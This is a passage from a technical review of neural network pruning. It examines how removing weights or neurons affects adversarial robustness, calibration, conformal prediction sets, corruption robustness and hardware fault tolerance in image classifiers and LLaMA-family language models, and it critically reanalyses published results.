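*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 for every image also outputs 0 for every attacked image, so adversarial training tends to favour these silent neurons. If all the neurons in a layer go silent, the earlier layers get no gradient and the later ones output the same values for every image. This is more likely when layers are narrow and $\varepsilon$ is large. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers, setting all the weights to zero minimizes the loss once $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

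Liu, Salzmann and colleagues' remedy is to start with $\varepsilon$ at 0 and raise it gradually to its final value. On MNIST with a final limit of 0.4, this lowered a LeNet's error under 100-step PGD from 10.9% to 8.5%. That network also trained without the remedy, but they argue that small networks need it most. Ye and colleagues tried seven weight initializations, with ten random seeds each and several optimizers. Training avoided the collapse with only two combinations of initialization and optimizer, and rarely even with those. They don't report raising $\varepsilon$ gradually, so their comparison probably overstates how much the smallest networks need pruning.

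They also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a small network trains well if it starts from the initial weights its neurons had in the large one. On MNIST, six of ten such networks collapsed, and the other four did well. A network of width 4 with initial weights from width 8 had 94.66% accuracy under PGD, compared with 94.27% for the pruned version. One of width 8 with initial weights from width 16 had 95.49%, compared with 95.44%. The other two did about three to four points worse than their pruned counterparts. The paper's abstract states that small networks can't be both robust and accurate without pruning, even with inherited initial weights, but in its experiments this holds only for the networks that collapsed.

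### Changing the rule or changing the retraining

Ye and colleagues used one rule for choosing filters, while *Beyond Pruning Criteria* (Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) compared five on three architectures. One rule chose channels at random, and the others ranked them by the size of their weights (magnitude), by weight times gradient (Taylor), by the curvature of the loss (Hessian), or by a version of magnitude that adjusts for differences between layers (LAMP). After fine-tuning, all five led to similar clean and robust accuracy. Both accuracies began to fall with every rule once pruning removed more than 60–70%.

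Random pruning wasn't always as good, however. With 75% of the arithmetic removed from a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under two-step PGD was 13.30% for magnitude pruning and 10.84% for random pruning. Changing the learning rate schedule from steps to a cosine curve made a slightly larger difference, lowering the accuracy for magnitude pruning to 9.57%.

They later revised the paper as *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (2024) and added tests with AutoAttack. Module robustness sensitivity measures how much a layer $l$ contributes to robustness:

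$$\mathrm{MRS}(l)=L_{\text{adv}}(W_l+\Delta)-L_{\text{adv}}(W_l),\qquad \|\Delta\|\le\epsilon\,\|W_l\|.$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images, and $\Delta$ is a small change to the layer's weights, computed with gradient steps to raise this loss. The method prunes more from layers with low sensitivity. The main text's formula can't be quite right, because it makes the layers' pruning shares add up to the overall target instead of averaging to it. With 20 layers and a target of 50%, each layer would lose only 2.5% on average. The appendix gives a different formula that meets the target.

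To isolate the effect of which channels are pruned, Bai and colleagues compared magnitude, Taylor and LAMP pruning, using the same adversarial fine-tuning for each. The three rules removed the same amount of arithmetic, so the layer sizes were probably the same too. Across two networks and two datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 differed between the rules by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The table reporting these results doesn't include random pruning, which would have been the most informative test.

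Changing the type of adversarial fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. TRADES trains on clean images and penalizes any change in the predictions under attack. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, after pruning removed about three quarters or more of the arithmetic:

| Network | TRADES | MART | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
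| ResNet | 51.95% | 40.47% | 30.45% |
| VGG | 51.18% | 46.58% | 37.10% |
| MobileViT | 43.07% | 38.17% | 26.68% |

MobileViT, a small network that mixes convolutions with attention, was an exception on SVHN, where PGD training did best.

The unpruned ResNet had 92.26% clean accuracy but only 10.96% under AutoAttack, so nearly all the robustness came from the fine-tuning. The mask had very little robustness to preserve, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the choice of neurons matters when pruning an already robust network. Bai and colleagues also didn't report fine-tuning the unpruned network in the same way, so their results don't show how much pruning reduced robustness.

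The accuracies under attack look too high. An ordinarily trained network should have almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. One pruned VGG-16 had 55.39%, about ten points more than the best unpruned, adversarially trained VGG-16 in an independent benchmark.

Results on Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-50 separate the steps more clearly, though only under PGD. Magnitude pruning removed 75% of the arithmetic and left 8.11% accuracy under attack. Simple adversarial fine-tuning raised this accuracy to 21.25%, and setting each layer's share of the pruning by its sensitivity raised it to 23.94%, with slightly less arithmetic removed. With Taylor pruning, the three accuracies were 7.46%, 21.30% and 25.26%. Adversarial fine-tuning thus added 13 or 14 points and the sensitivity-based shares added 3 or 4, while magnitude and Taylor pruning were within 1.4 points of each other at every stage.

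More attacked images aren't always better. In the first version of the paper, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned ResNet-56 with different shares of attacked images and tested it with PGD at 2/255:

| Share of attacked images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.31% | 44.25% |
| 20% | 93.96% | 66.81% |
| 50% | 93.41% | 67.86% |
| 100% | 23.00% | 46.49% |

The last row can't be a true measure of robustness. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. This network had probably learned to recognize the patterns that the attack adds, and it failed on images without them.

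### Retesting the methods with one attack

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that 17 of them had no AutoAttack results, in some cases because the method is older than AutoAttack. They obtained working code for 11 methods, pruned ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with each, and ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. Four of the methods can remove whole filters. These are their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

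| Network and method | Unpruned | 50% pruned | 75% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RAP-ADMM | 44.42% | 42.68% | 40.79% | 37.30% |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.48% | 42.73% | 42.09% | 41.59% |
| ResNet-18, PwoA | 49.48% | 44.79% | 37.85% | 28.56% |
| ResNet-18, TwinRep | none | 45.58% | 45.21% | 44.30% |
| VGG-16, RAP-ADMM | 41.59% | 39.67% | 37.74% | 31.79% |
| VGG-16, HARP | 45.09% | 40.01% | 39.14% | 35.62% |
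| VGG-16, PwoA | 45.09% | 30.15% | 24.91% | 18.39% |
| VGG-16, TwinRep | none | 43.13% | 42.77% | 42.14% |

TwinRep leads at every level. It represents each weight as the product of two factors, trains both factors adversarially and removes the filters with the smallest resulting weights. Because it prunes during training, there is no unpruned parent to compare it with. On SVHN, TwinRep leads with VGG-16 and HARP leads with ResNet-18. For pruning individual weights on CIFAR-10, HARP and FlyingBird do best overall. Both adjust the share of weights that each layer keeps.

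The ranking can also depend on the attack limit $\varepsilon$. When Piras and colleagues plotted accuracy against $\varepsilon$ for three methods that remove individual weights, HARP was the most robust at small limits, FlyingBird around 8/255 and HYDRA at larger ones.

RAP-ADMM and PwoA choose filters in much the same way but retrain differently. RAP-ADMM fine-tunes on attacked images, while PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate the robust network it came from. PwoA starts from more robust networks, yet at 90% pruning its robust accuracy is 9 points lower on ResNet-18 and 13 points lower on VGG-16. Its ResNet-18 still has higher clean accuracy, 76.41% compared with 70.53%.

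HARP's results also suggest that retraining matters. A ResNet-18 lost almost seven points of robustness when HARP pruned half of it, but only about one more as pruning rose to 90%. If lost capacity were the main cause, the loss should have grown more. In the later S2AP experiments, the same architecture lost no robustness when HARP cut its arithmetic to a quarter. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 that HARP had pruned by half was more robust than the unpruned network (45.82% against 42.08%).

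The new scores are lower than the original PGD scores. For filter pruning, RAP-ADMM's six scores fell by 1.7 to 3.3 points, and TwinRep's only comparable score fell from 48.60% to 45.58%. For pruning single weights, the scores fell by 2.9 to 6.4 points. The stronger attack probably explains most of the drop, but Piras and colleagues also trained the networks again, sometimes at a slightly different sparsity.

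Piras and colleagues also tested whether complicated pruning rules do much better than simple ones. Removing the smallest 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, with the same share from every layer, left 39.69% robust accuracy. Using LAMP to set each layer's share raised it to 42.19%. HYDRA, which learns a score for every weight but removes the same share from every layer, reached 43.34%. At 99% sparsity, the three results were 30.04%, 36.98% and 38.80%. Choosing better layer shares may therefore provide much of a learned mask's gain over a simple one, with almost no extra computation. These results are for single weights, and Piras and colleagues didn't run the same test for filters.

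### How much each factor explains

Retraining has the largest effect in these experiments. Including attacked images in the fine-tuning raised the score by 13 or 14 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and the type of adversarial training changed it by up to 21 points on CIFAR-10. The 21-point figure probably overstates the effect for a network that is already robust. Reducing capacity has little effect until most of the network is gone, when it lowers the score by ten points or more. The choice of which channels to keep within each layer changed the score by about two points at most. Many scores fell by at least that much when AutoAttack replaced PGD.

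How much the mask, the remaining capacity and the retraining each affect robustness depends on the other two. In the ResNet-18 tests of Piras and colleagues, HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning that removes the same share of weights from every layer grew from 3.7 points at 90% sparsity to 8.8 at 99%, so the choice of weights seems to matter more when fewer are kept. The share of weights each layer keeps is part of both the mask and the capacity, and it can matter more than which weights are kept within a layer.

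For masks learned during training, the missing control is a network that loses randomly chosen neurons on the same schedule. If the learned gates close 10 neurons in the first layer by epoch 20, and 30 neurons in the second layer by epoch 40, the control should close the same number in each layer at the same times, with the same attacks and number of updates. Shuffling the finished mask wouldn't be a fair control, because a neuron whose gate closed early has hardly trained since, so the shuffled network would replace well-trained neurons with barely trained ones.

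Madaan and colleagues came close to isolating the mask's effect when they compared masks learned on clean and attacked images, but the two masks may have kept different numbers of neurons in each layer. TwinRep would need a second control, an unpruned network trained the same way. Without it, the benchmark can't show whether TwinRep's lead comes from its mask or from how it trains the weights.

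## Calibration and robustness to accidental disturbances

A pruned network can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Its confidence may no longer match its accuracy, and fog, camera noise or a faulty memory cell may cause more errors than before pruning. Robust accuracy measures performance against attacks that search for the worst change within a limit, so it doesn't show how accidental disturbances affect the network.

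### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

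Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a network sorts 100 images into two classes, so its confidence is always at least 50%, and we use two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Confidence before pruning | Confidence after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 60% | 55% |
| 75–100% | 80 | 72 (90%) | 95% | 81% |

Before pruning, the ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. After pruning, it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08. Accuracy stays at 84%. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns the logits into probabilities. In this example, pruning halved every logit. The class with the larger logit still has the higher probability, so no prediction changes, but every probability moves towards 50%.

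A low ECE doesn't make a network useful. A network that gives every image a confidence of 50% and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

Many pruning papers also use "calibration" in a sense unrelated to confidence. Their "calibration data" is selection data, the examples that a method runs through the network to decide what to prune. *ReCal* (2026) "calibrates" pruning by giving more weight to the pieces of text that pruning damages most, and *NIRVANA* (2025) studies how the length, number and quality of such examples affect the pruned model. Both meanings occur in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), which chooses layers with eight sequences of "calibration data" and then measures the pruned models' ECE.

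### What rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z_i$ by one number $T$ before the network turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose $T$ on labelled examples held out from training. In the example above, $T=0.5$ doubles the logits and brings the ECE back to 0.04. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes the same for every image, so it can't correct a wrong prediction.

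Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, tested rescaling after removing whole neurons from a network that predicts collisions from dashcam video. The network has 12 blocks, each with 3,072 neurons in its feed-forward layer. Zhou used 48 clips to rank the neurons by their output times the gradient of the collision score, then set the outputs of the lowest-ranked neurons to zero without retraining. In the table, AUC is the chance that a clip with a collision gets a higher score than one without, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. It is given first for the usual threshold of 0.5 and then for a threshold chosen on separate clips.

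| Neurons kept | AUC | Spread of logits | ECE | ECE after rescaling | Balanced accuracy, usual threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.793 | 2.51 | 0.158 | 0.069 | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| 80% | 0.785 | 1.85 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 69.5% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 0.753 | 0.84 | 0.236 | 0.064 | 57.5% | 67.7% |
| 30% | 0.641 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.064 | 55.1% | 59.3% |
| 20% | 0.416 | 0.12 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 48.9% | 49.9% |

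Removing a fifth of the neurons improved calibration, probably because the full network was overconfident and smaller logits corrected some of that. Removing half made calibration much worse, although the network still ranked the clips nearly as well as before. (With randomly chosen neurons, the AUC at this level was only 0.529.)

Pruning must also have shifted the scores towards one class, because smaller logits alone can't explain why accuracy at the usual threshold fell by almost 14 points. Dividing the logits by a constant never moves a probability across 0.5. Zhou's rescaling method, Platt scaling, can correct a shift because it computes the probability as $\sigma(az+b)$, where $a$ works like a temperature and $b$ moves all the scores up or down.

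The last row shows the weakness of ECE. With 20% of the neurons left, the network ranks clips worse than random guessing would, but its ECE after rescaling is the lowest in the table. This is probably because the rescaled network gives nearly every clip the same probability, close to the overall share of collisions.

A temperature chosen before pruning may not suit the pruned network. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) tested this on models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, though the pruning removed pieces of the image instead of neurons. With the unpruned model's temperature, one pruned version had an ECE of 0.178, and the ECE of two others rose from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Choosing a new temperature for each version brought every ECE to 0.07 or less.

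But the new temperature didn't make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for that task stayed at 0.674 for the worst version, compared with 0.801 for the unpruned model. A correction that also took the answer into account raised it to at least 0.81, because most of the errors were "no" answers about objects that were in the picture. Open-ended questions don't allow this kind of correction.

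Accuracy is a poor guide to whether recalibration is needed. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 whole attention layers from five language models. Mistral 7B lost only about one point on a set of school science questions when they removed eight of its 32 attention layers, but its ECE tended to rise as they removed more layers. But Qwen-3's ECE improved on sentiment classification tasks. They suggest that its confidence and accuracy fell together on these tasks. ECE also varied more when the answer was a single short word, perhaps because small errors average out over longer answers.

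### A benchmark of pruned image classifiers

Zhou didn't retrain the pruned network, but most pruning methods include retraining. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) compared three methods on CIFAR-10, each followed by 40 epochs of fine-tuning. The first removes the smallest individual weights, the second removes the filters with the smallest weights, and the third, network slimming, removes the channels with the smallest learned scaling factors. They pruned from 10% to 70% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each experiment three times.

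They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

| What they removed | Network | ECE similar or lower | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights | VGG-19, ResNet-110 | Up to 70% | Similar or higher |
| Whole filters | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | Up to 50% | Similar or higher |
| Whole channels | VGG-19 | Up to 40% | Similar |
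| Whole channels | ResNet-164 | Up to 50% | Falls from about 60% |

Beyond these levels, the ECE of networks with pruned filters or channels rose only slightly. Networks with single weights pruned had a lower ECE than the unpruned network at every level.

Severe damage to the images had a much larger effect than pruning. Accuracy fell from above 90% on clean images to below 55% at the highest severity, and the ECE rose by more than 400%. Pruning didn't worsen calibration on damaged images.

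Mitra and colleagues report no negative effect of pruning on robustness to such damage, but their own ResNet-164 is a counterexample. Their filter results for ResNet-110 are also weaker evidence than they look, because they pruned only the first layer of each block in the first of the network's three stages. With the standard layer sizes, that stage holds about 5% of the weights, so a pruning ratio of 50% removes only about 2.4% of the network. Such a small cut is unlikely to do much harm. Network slimming used one threshold for the whole network, so its results are better evidence about the effect of losing many neurons.

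As with robustness to attacks, retraining may explain part of the improvement, because the paper describes fine-tuning only for the pruned networks.

### Better calibration from a Bayesian prior

Some methods try to improve calibration through the way they prune. The method of Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Sparse Deep Learning*, removes single weights. It assumes that each weight comes from one of two bell curves centred on zero, a wide one for useful weights and a very narrow one for the rest:

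$$\theta_j\sim\lambda\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma_1^2)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma_0^2),\qquad \sigma_0\ll\sigma_1$$

The network first trains without this prior. The method then phases the prior in and makes the narrow curve even narrower, which pulls many weights towards zero. Finally, it removes every weight that is more likely to have come from the narrow curve and trains the remaining weights a little further.

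The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over three runs. DPF is a pruning method that lets removed weights return. The last column shows the results of averaging the predictions of 75 networks that a variant of the method produces late in training.

| Network | Weights left | ECE, unpruned | ECE, DPF | ECE, Bayesian method | ECE, average of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 20% | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
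| ResNet-20 | 10% | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-32 | 10% | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-32 | 5% | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The Bayesian networks have a lower ECE than the unpruned ones, while the DPF networks have a higher one, so removing weights alone doesn't improve calibration. The lowest values come from averaging many networks, which would take far more compute to run than a single pruned network.

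The unpruned networks are still better on the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which penalizes wrong predictions as well as poor calibration. When ResNet-20 was pruned to 10% of its weights, this measure rose from 0.228 to 0.262, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.3%. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative that takes little compute, an unpruned network with temperature scaling. The paper's subtitle calls the framework "immune" to miscalibration, but an ECE of 0.018 is still some miscalibration, and the supporting theory describes what happens as the amount of training data grows without limit.

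### Why prediction sets grow after pruning

Instead of one label with a confidence, a network can return a set of labels that should contain the right one, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such sets. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, use it to measure what pruning does to a language model that classifies text. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take 1,024 labelled examples that had no part in training or pruning, and compute the score $s(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$ of each correct label. A high score means that the model gave the correct label a low probability.
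2. Sort the scores and take the 923rd smallest as the threshold $\hat q$. (The rank is $0.9\times1{,}025$, rounded up.)
3. For a new text, return every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

If the new text comes from the same source as the 1,024 examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to have any of the 1,025 possible ranks. The probability that it is among the lowest 923 is therefore 923/1,025, just over 90%. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, so it still holds after pruning, as long as engineers compute a new threshold for the pruned model.

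Pruning can make the prediction sets larger. Suppose a model gives four labels probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the threshold for including a label is 0.2, so the set has one label. After pruning, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. If the pruned model also gives many correct labels less probability than before, the threshold may have to fall to 0.1 to keep coverage at 90%, and the set then contains all four labels. Temperature scaling can't undo this, because it can't restore distinctions between labels that the pruned model no longer makes.

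A small change in the scores does limited harm because the only labels it can add to the prediction set are those that scored just above the old threshold $\hat q$. If pruning changes every score by at most $\epsilon$, the threshold rises by at most $\epsilon$, so any label in the new set had an old score of at most $\hat q+2\epsilon$.

Shihab and colleagues use this idea to choose which single weights to remove. They estimate how far removing a weight $\theta_j$ would move the correct label's score:

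$$I_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\theta_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

They then mix this with the importance score of an existing method, either Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, or SparseGPT, which is designed to preserve each layer's output. The existing score always counts for at least half. They choose the mix on separate data, taking the one that gives the smallest sets while lowering accuracy by no more than two points.

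The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for Qwen2.5-1.5B with half of its weights removed. The task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories.

| Pruning method | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 31.0% | 0.901 | 11.2 |
| Wanda with the new score | 29.5% | 0.902 | 9.0 |
| SparseGPT | 34.7% | 0.901 | 10.1 |
| SparseGPT with the new score | 36.6% | 0.902 | 8.6 |

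All four versions have nearly the same coverage because the conformal threshold determines it, not the pruning method. Randomly drawn label sets would need 12.6 of the 14 categories to reach 90% coverage, so a set size of 11.2 is only slightly better than random. The new score makes the sets smaller, but they still contain more than half of the categories.

Shihab and colleagues tested two other models on this task, both unpruned and pruned, and the results show how much the sets grow. They pruned RoBERTa, a small language model, by removing the smallest weights, and Llama-3-8B with SparseGPT.

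| Model | Unpruned | Half the weights removed | With the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, set size | 1.43 | 2.31 | 1.88 |
| RoBERTa, accuracy | 96.3% | 93.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, set size | 4.5 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy | 78% | 61% | 65% |

For RoBERTa, accuracy fell by only three points, but the sets grew by more than 60%. The new score reversed about half of the growth for RoBERTa and less than half for Llama.

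Much of the benefit comes from using gradients and labels at all. When Shihab and colleagues combined Wanda with an older gradient score unrelated to conformal prediction, Qwen's prediction sets shrank from 11.2 labels to 9.2. The new score gave 9.0, a difference within the error bars, but its accuracy was much lower, at 29.7% compared with 35.2% for the older score. A version that also uses wrong labels close to the threshold reached 8.4 labels but took nearly nine times as long as plain Wanda.

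The team also withdrew some of its earlier results after an audit. These results included prediction sets that always contained every label but had a reported coverage below 100%, which is impossible.

The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so fog or a new camera can break it. It is also an average over all inputs. If 90% of inputs are common and have 95% coverage, and the other 10% are rare and have 45%, the overall coverage is still 90%.

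### Errors that concentrate in certain images

Pruning seems to harm some inputs much more than others. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several sparsities, removing the smallest individual weights during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether pruning changed its accuracy by a different amount than it changed overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned networks.

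| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a different prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by four points, but accuracy on almost two thirds of the classes changed by an unusual amount. Some of these classes did better than average, though the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

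The effect is much less certain at low sparsity. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if its p-value was at most 0.05, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would qualify by chance, not far below the 68 they found at 30% sparsity. The image counts should also be compared with a baseline without pruning. Storing the unpruned networks' weights with half as many bits left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, but still changed the predictions for 2,019 images, only slightly fewer than pruning half the weights did.

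At 90% sparsity, the affected images made up about 10% of the test set. They are hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Hooker's team asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others, and found that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the "forgetting" therefore concerns images with no clear right answer, but an engineer whose network must tell similar objects apart should check those classes separately after pruning.

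These experiments removed single weights. Removing a whole neuron takes away everything it contributed to every class, so the damage could be distributed differently.

### Noise, blur and fog

Hooker and colleagues also tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs corrupted in much the same way as those in CIFAR-10-C. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5% of its original value on clean images, by 8% on images with altered brightness and by 40% on images with shot noise, the grain that appears in low light.

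Two years later, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that the pruning method was to blame. They compared six ways of removing single weights on five networks, with 50% to 95% of the weights removed and five runs of each combination. On CIFAR-10-C, the results depended on the type of method:

- Pruning a trained network and fine-tuning it, or pruning gradually during training as Hooker's team did, lowered accuracy on damaged images, especially at high sparsity.
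- Rewinding raised it moderately. These methods prune a little, go back to an early point in the learning rate schedule, train the network in full again, and repeat. One version also resets the surviving weights to their early values.
- Learning a mask over random weights raised it most, sometimes at a small cost in clean accuracy. These methods never train the size of the weights. They only learn which ones to keep, and larger networks could lose more weights this way without harm.

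Rewinding involves many complete rounds of training, so extra training may account for some of its gains. Extra training less easily explains the success of the random-weight methods. They may succeed because a mask over fixed weights has less freedom to fit fine details of the training images, but the experiments don't test this.

The fine-tuning results seem to conflict with those of Mitra and colleagues, who found no drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after removing individual weights. But they removed at most 70% of the weights, and Diffenderfer and colleagues saw the clearest drops above that level. *SAFE* (2025) later reported better accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from a pruning method that looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss.

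There is much less evidence on pruning whole neurons. Mitra's team found a loss in one of its four networks with pruned filters or channels. The team also cites a 2021 workshop paper in which removing filters lowered accuracy on damaged images more than removing single weights did. Neither group tested masks learned with gates and a budget, so it is unknown whether such masks would behave more like fine-tuning or like the masks over random weights.

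### Weights that fail in hardware

Accidents can also damage the network itself. On some specialized chips, each weight is stored in its own memory cell, and a faulty cell can get stuck at zero. This has the same effect as pruning a random weight without retraining. Such faults might harm a pruned network more, because it has fewer weights left.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this in software on a small MNIST network with three convolutional layers. They trained it adversarially, removed up to 80% of its weights, starting with the smallest, and retrained it. Then they set a growing share of the surviving weights to zero at random. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs, with PGD at $\varepsilon=0.3$ as the attack.

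| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | Clean, 40% faulty | Under PGD, 40% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

With 40% of the surviving weights faulty, the unpruned network has 60% of its original weights and the most heavily pruned one has 12%, but their clean accuracies are similar. Moderate pruning seems to help, but this could be chance, because the 23-point gap between the unpruned network and the one with 40% of its weights pruned is only about 1.7 standard errors. With 80% of the weights faulty, every version is close to guessing.

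Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning didn't significantly increase sensitivity to faults. But with five runs and standard deviations of up to 31 points, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. They also found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinarily trained ones, with a clear gap once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Injecting faults requires no retraining, so testing hundreds of random fault patterns on each trained network would take little compute and would show how much of the spread comes from the faults and how much from training.

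## Removing neurons from language models

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

### What a feed-forward neuron does

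Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers $x$, with 4,096 entries in LLaMA-7B. Huang and colleagues write the contribution of neuron $j$ as

$$f_j(x)=\varphi(x\cdot u_j)\,(x\cdot g_j)\,v_j.$$

The neuron has two lists of incoming weights, $u_j$ and $g_j$, and one list of outgoing weights, $v_j$. The incoming weights and the nonlinear function $\varphi$ produce a single number, the neuron's activation, which scales $v_j$. The layer sums the contributions of all its neurons and adds the total to $x$.

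Deleting a neuron deletes all three of its lists, or 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, and these neurons hold about 4.3 billion of the model's 6.7 billion weights. The list $x$ stays the same length, so nothing else in the model has to change. Shortening $x$ is harder because the same entry has to be removed from every layer at once, as with a channel in a residual network.

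### Masks with a fixed target shape

Layers of unequal size slow a model down, so in *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) fixed the layer sizes in advance, copying them from existing models. They pruned LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. They put hard concrete gates on whole layers, attention heads, feed-forward neurons and the entries of $x$, and used a Lagrangian budget for each layer to push its numbers of heads and neurons towards the target. They trained the gates and weights together on 0.4 billion tokens, then kept the highest-scoring units and trained the smaller model on another 50 billion tokens.

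Right after pruning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the fixed shape had a perplexity of 10.3, compared with 9.1 when the mask determined the layer sizes, but it generated 58 tokens per second instead of 51. Training on about half a billion more tokens closed the gap in perplexity.

On 11 benchmarks, the original model averaged 64.6%, the 2.7-billion-parameter version 56.7% and the smallest 51.0%. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, averaged 55.7%. Pruning therefore takes less compute than training a small model from scratch, provided that the large model already exists. Here, the large model had trained on two trillion tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge with four answers per question, fell much more than the average did, from 46.6% to 26.4%, barely better than guessing. Other models of about three billion parameters did no better, so the drop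 may be due to the model's small size rather than the pruning.

As with image networks, retraining removed much of the difference between masks. Xia and colleagues divided 4.8 billion tokens between the mask search and retraining. Raising the search's share from 0.2 to 1.6 billion tokens lowered perplexity from 12.99 to 8.04 before retraining, but only from 7.46 to 7.08 after it. The search takes about five times as long per token as retraining, so getting the lower perplexity took roughly twice as long overall.

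Huang and colleagues avoid most of this computation because they train only the mask, on 30 million tokens. Training the mask for LLaMA-7B takes about 40 minutes on four GPUs. On LLaMA-2-7B, average benchmark accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.8% with 20% of the heads and neurons removed, and to 56.7% with half removed. The larger LLaMA-13B lost less accuracy with half removed, falling from 68.8% to 62.1%. On a consumer graphics card, the pruned LLaMA-7B handled 1.36 times as many requests per second with 20% removed and 2.20 times as many with half removed.

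They also pruned LLaMA-2-7B with a simpler rule and fine-tuned it on 120 million tokens, four times as many as their mask search used. The pruned model reached only 63.0% at 20% sparsity. But the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights (about 20 million for a model of this size), so retraining the whole model might have closed the gap.

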